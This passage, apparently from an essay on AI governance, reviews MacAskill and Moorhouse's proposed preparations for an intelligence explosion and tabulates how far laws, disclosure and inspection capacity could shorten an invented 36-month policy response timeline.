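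MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools before an intelligence explosion starts, so that people are already using them when it does. They want AI to help people find out what is true, make deals and get advice on decisions. The other preparations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are:

- spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties, so that nobody gains extreme power
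- making it more likely that the politicians and company leaders in charge are responsible, competent and accountable
- removing bureaucratic obstacles that would stop governments from using advanced AI
- starting early on rules for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space
- raising awareness, so that people need less time to catch up when a decision is due.

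They accept that future AI could solve many problems better than people can today, so some preparation would be wasted. They reply that certain problems will arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does, and that some solutions are possible only before then. This is convincing for slow institutions and for agreements to share power. It is less clearly true of property in space. Today's officials know little about the subject, and waiting a decade to write the rules might do no harm if nobody could claim anything in the meantime.

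### How much time each method could save

The table shows how much each method could at best take off the invented 36-month timetable, if capability doubles every six months.

| Preparation | Step it shortens | Total delay | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 36 months | 64-fold |
| Prompt release or disclosure | Noticing takes no time | 34 months | 51-fold |
| Citizens deliberate beforehand | Forming a view takes no time | 32 months | 40-fold |
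| Draft bill ready | Deciding takes 3 months instead of 12 | 27 months | 23-fold |
| Law with a trigger already in force | Forming a view, making it a priority and deciding take no time | 14 months | 5-fold |
| The same law, with trained inspectors ready | Putting it into effect also falls to 1 month | 3 months | 41% |

A law already in force saves the most time because Congress doesn't have to wait for attention and then argue. Release, disclosure and deliberation save less time but still matter, because they are meant to help people notice the danger and form a view, and Congress is unlikely to pass such a law unless enough people have done so. An if-then promise by a company could save about as much time as a law, but only for that company and only as long as it keeps the promise.

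The last row assumes that officials can tell immediately whether a model has crossed the threshold. If they needed the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic, the delay would increase from three months to about five and a half, and capability would nearly double. Legislators could avoid much of this by putting the burden of proof on the company, so that the restrictions apply whenever early tests are ambiguous and end when the company shows its model is below the threshold.
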